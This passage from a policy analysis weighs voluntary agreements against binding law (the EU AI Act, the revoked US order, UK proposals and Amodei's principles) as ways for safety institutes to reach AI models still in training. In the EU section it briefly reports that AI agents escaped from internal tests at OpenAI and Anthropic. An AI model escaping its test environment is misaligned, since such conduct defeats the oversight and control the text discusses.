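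Developers also gain from cooperating. OpenAI wrote that it could draw on the governments' national security expertise, and that ongoing work can be more valuable than a single pre-release test. Cooperating may also help its reputation. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

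This may well work for practices that outsiders can see. It works less well for access to checkpoints, which a candidate would usually know about only if the developer or the institute announced it. Amodei also concedes that the mechanism is stronger when the responsible company is in the lead. In the November essay, he argued that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

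A stronger argument for voluntary terms is that trust can lead companies to give access to systems that a minimal legal duty would not cover. OpenAI, for example, showed UK AISI the reasoning of its safety monitors. A company that only wanted to comply with a law might provide a login and wait for the deadline to pass.

A legal duty can require more than minimal access, though. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask a developer for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the evaluators' activity, and the developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. As written, the regulation allows deeper access than any published voluntary agreement.

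Still, a law can compel access more easily than cooperation. A regulator could demand documents on an unfinished model's known faults, but would struggle to make a busy engineer discuss them openly.

### The case against

The simplest objection to voluntary terms is that companies can leave. A developer can stop cooperating because it has new managers or a tight schedule, or because it dislikes what the testers found. The institute is most likely to lose access when a company has something to hide, which is also when access would be most valuable.

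In the United States, voluntary testing agreements have outlasted a binding reporting requirement. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers to report on their training runs, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. The August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, yet they survived the change of president and were still in place, in renegotiated form, in May 2026. Defenders of voluntary terms can fairly cite this record, but it is stronger evidence that executive orders are fragile than that voluntary terms are durable, since a president can revoke an order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

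Rivals also don't have to join. By May 2026 CAISI had announced agreements with five developers. Meta was not among them, although it signed the White House accord in September. A developer that opens its training runs has to commit staff time and accept some risk of a leak, while a competitor that keeps its runs closed avoids both. Amodei makes a similar argument for legislation, writing that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Amodei has a commercial interest in imposing on rivals the burdens Anthropic has already accepted, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

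Secrecy makes the other problems worse, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping its word. Developers publish a great deal, but Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei admits in his September essay that Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit" in reports that run to hundreds of pages. Amodei's remedy is the embedded evaluator. Outsiders would then trust the evaluator's reports instead of the company's, provided that the evaluator can publish freely.

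A law wouldn't end the secrecy, because the EU's rules protect business secrets and a regulator might never disclose that it had asked for a checkpoint. But a refusal would leave a formal record, since the regulator must make its request in writing and state a legal basis and a deadline. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer may refuse just by not answering an email.

Finally, another government can intervene, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026 when it asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Under a British law requiring access, the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and they might well have obeyed their own. But the law would have given them a reason to refuse the White House, or at least to bargain.

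The critics are right that voluntary terms don't guarantee access during training, and the defenders don't really dispute this. The defenders have shown that willing developers provide better access than reluctant ones. A sensible law would therefore set minimum requirements, especially for notice and keeping checkpoints, and leave developers free to offer more.

### Do binding rules reach unfinished models?

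A law that applies only once a model is released would secure access during training no better than the present agreements do. Only some existing rules and current proposals apply earlier, and a requirement to report a training run does not give a safety institute access to the model.

| Route | Status | Notice of a training run | Access to an unfinished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes, for ongoing and planned runs | No |
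| EU AI Act, notification | In force | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations | No |
| EU AI Act, evaluation | In force | Not applicable | Possibly, but in dispute |
| UK statutory testing | Under discussion | Not specified | Not specified; the debate is about testing before deployment |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Proposal | Risk assessment when training begins | Probably for embedded evaluators, unclear for government testers |

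#### The 2023 American reporting duty

Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. According to the text on GovInfo, companies had to keep the government informed about any current or planned training of such models. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and how they protected the training process and model weights. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

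The duty therefore covered unfinished models but required only reports on them. A company could have complied fully without letting any official query a checkpoint. US AISI could still have learned from a report that a large run was under way and asked for a checkpoint under its 2024 memoranda. After the revocation, which the Congressional Research Service dates to 20 January 2025, US AISI had to rely on the companies to volunteer this information, unless the memoranda contain an unpublished notice clause.

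#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act also requires developers to give notice of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk particular to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will meet it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects developers to estimate the total number of operations before a large run starts. The law's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that developers can know whether a model will cross the threshold because they have to allocate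 computing in advance.

Suppose a developer plans a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady pace. Because the developer knows the total before day 1, its notice to the Commission should arrive around the start of the run or earlier. If the two-week notice period began only when the run crossed the EU threshold on day 20, the notice could arrive as late as day 34. The same run would have stayed below the general threshold in Biden's order, so the American government might not have heard of it.

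Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. Notice alone does not give the Commission this access. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide it, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Whether this power covers a model in training depends on a definition in Article 3(63) of the Act, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this could exclude almost every checkpoint, because training a model is part of developing it. TNW reported in October 2026 that AI agents had escaped from internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some lawyers thought a research exemption put those tests outside the law's scope.

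The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading. They treat a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the obligations apply once a model qualifies as general-purpose and continue through all later development. On this reading, the exemption would protect experiments that a company never means to sell, but a model it plans to sell would be covered from the beginning.

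The broader reading seems more plausible, since a duty to announce a model before its training ends would be odd in a law that otherwise ignored unfinished models. But an intermediate reading is possible, in which the obligations begin only when the developer puts the model on the market and then also cover how it was trained. Under that reading, the Commission could demand records and old checkpoints, but not access during the run. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer that wanted to resist could probably argue the point until its training run was over.

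Even on the broadest reading, Article 92 is better suited to investigations than to routine testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it requested is insufficient, or when its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. It must also consult a board of member states, and the Commission must then issue a decision specifying the kind of access and the deadline. Each step takes time, and no rule entitles the AI Office to monthly checkpoints.

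The EU's code of practice details how developers can meet their obligations, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they can also show compliance by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the code. A developer could provide the code's 20 business days for outside evaluations after training had finished, so the code can improve a test without making it happen earlier.

#### The British debate

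British politicians who want a law have mostly asked for testing before release. In a House of Commons exchange in May 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, one MP called reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, since UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The exchange ended with Narayan, the AI minister, pointing to existing law and to "ongoing conversations on further policy".

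Dodds's example supports stronger consequences after a test, but testing Grok earlier in its training would not obviously have prevented the images. A law making the present practice compulsory would secure access to a near-final model, which would be valuable given what happened with Mythos 5.1. It would secure access to a checkpoint from earlier in training only if Parliament included that requirement.

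eWeek notes that a statutory duty to test would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. An agent is closer to what customers use, but developers often finish the tools and access last. If the law covered only complete agents, it might not require testing until after the model's training had ended.

Britain would also need a way to reach training runs abroad. The most practical way would probably be to let a developer offer a model in Britain only if it had given UK AISI certain checkpoints during training. The EU similarly ties its rules to placing a model on its market. A developer that found this requirement too burdensome could launch only in other countries, and it could certainly avoid the requirement for a model it used only internally.

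#### American proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal framework that relied on independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and an assignment system would prevent them from picking the most lenient one. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the evaluator would review the developer's own tests and risk reports. The proposal also calls for evaluators to have "sufficient access to frontier models", but doesn't specify at what stage of development. An evaluator could do the job as described with documents and a finished model.

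Amodei's November principles go further and would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and to share key sensitive information with evaluators or regulators. There is no model to test when training begins, so the assessment at that stage would be a forecast. But if companies sent it to CAISI, it would restore roughly the notice that Biden's order had provided, and CAISI could use it to plan its tests.

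Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Stanton's account doesn't specify when the tests would happen, so testing only release candidates might be enough. Since Amodei also wants a risk assessment before internal use, the tests might come before that point too, but whoever drafts the law would have to decide this.

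The principle most likely to cover a training run in progress is the requirement that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. The similar evaluators in Amodei's September essay were to examine training pipelines, and someone with employee-like access would normally know when a large run was under way. But "roughly" leaves room for exceptions, and even employees often can't open every checkpoint. The evaluators would also be outside organisations, so CAISI would learn what they found only if the law required them to report to it or gave CAISI's own staff the same access.

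None of this is law, and it may not become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that he expected too few Republicans to join them in overriding a veto. Until a law passes, the US government's access to models during training will depend on what each developer agrees to.
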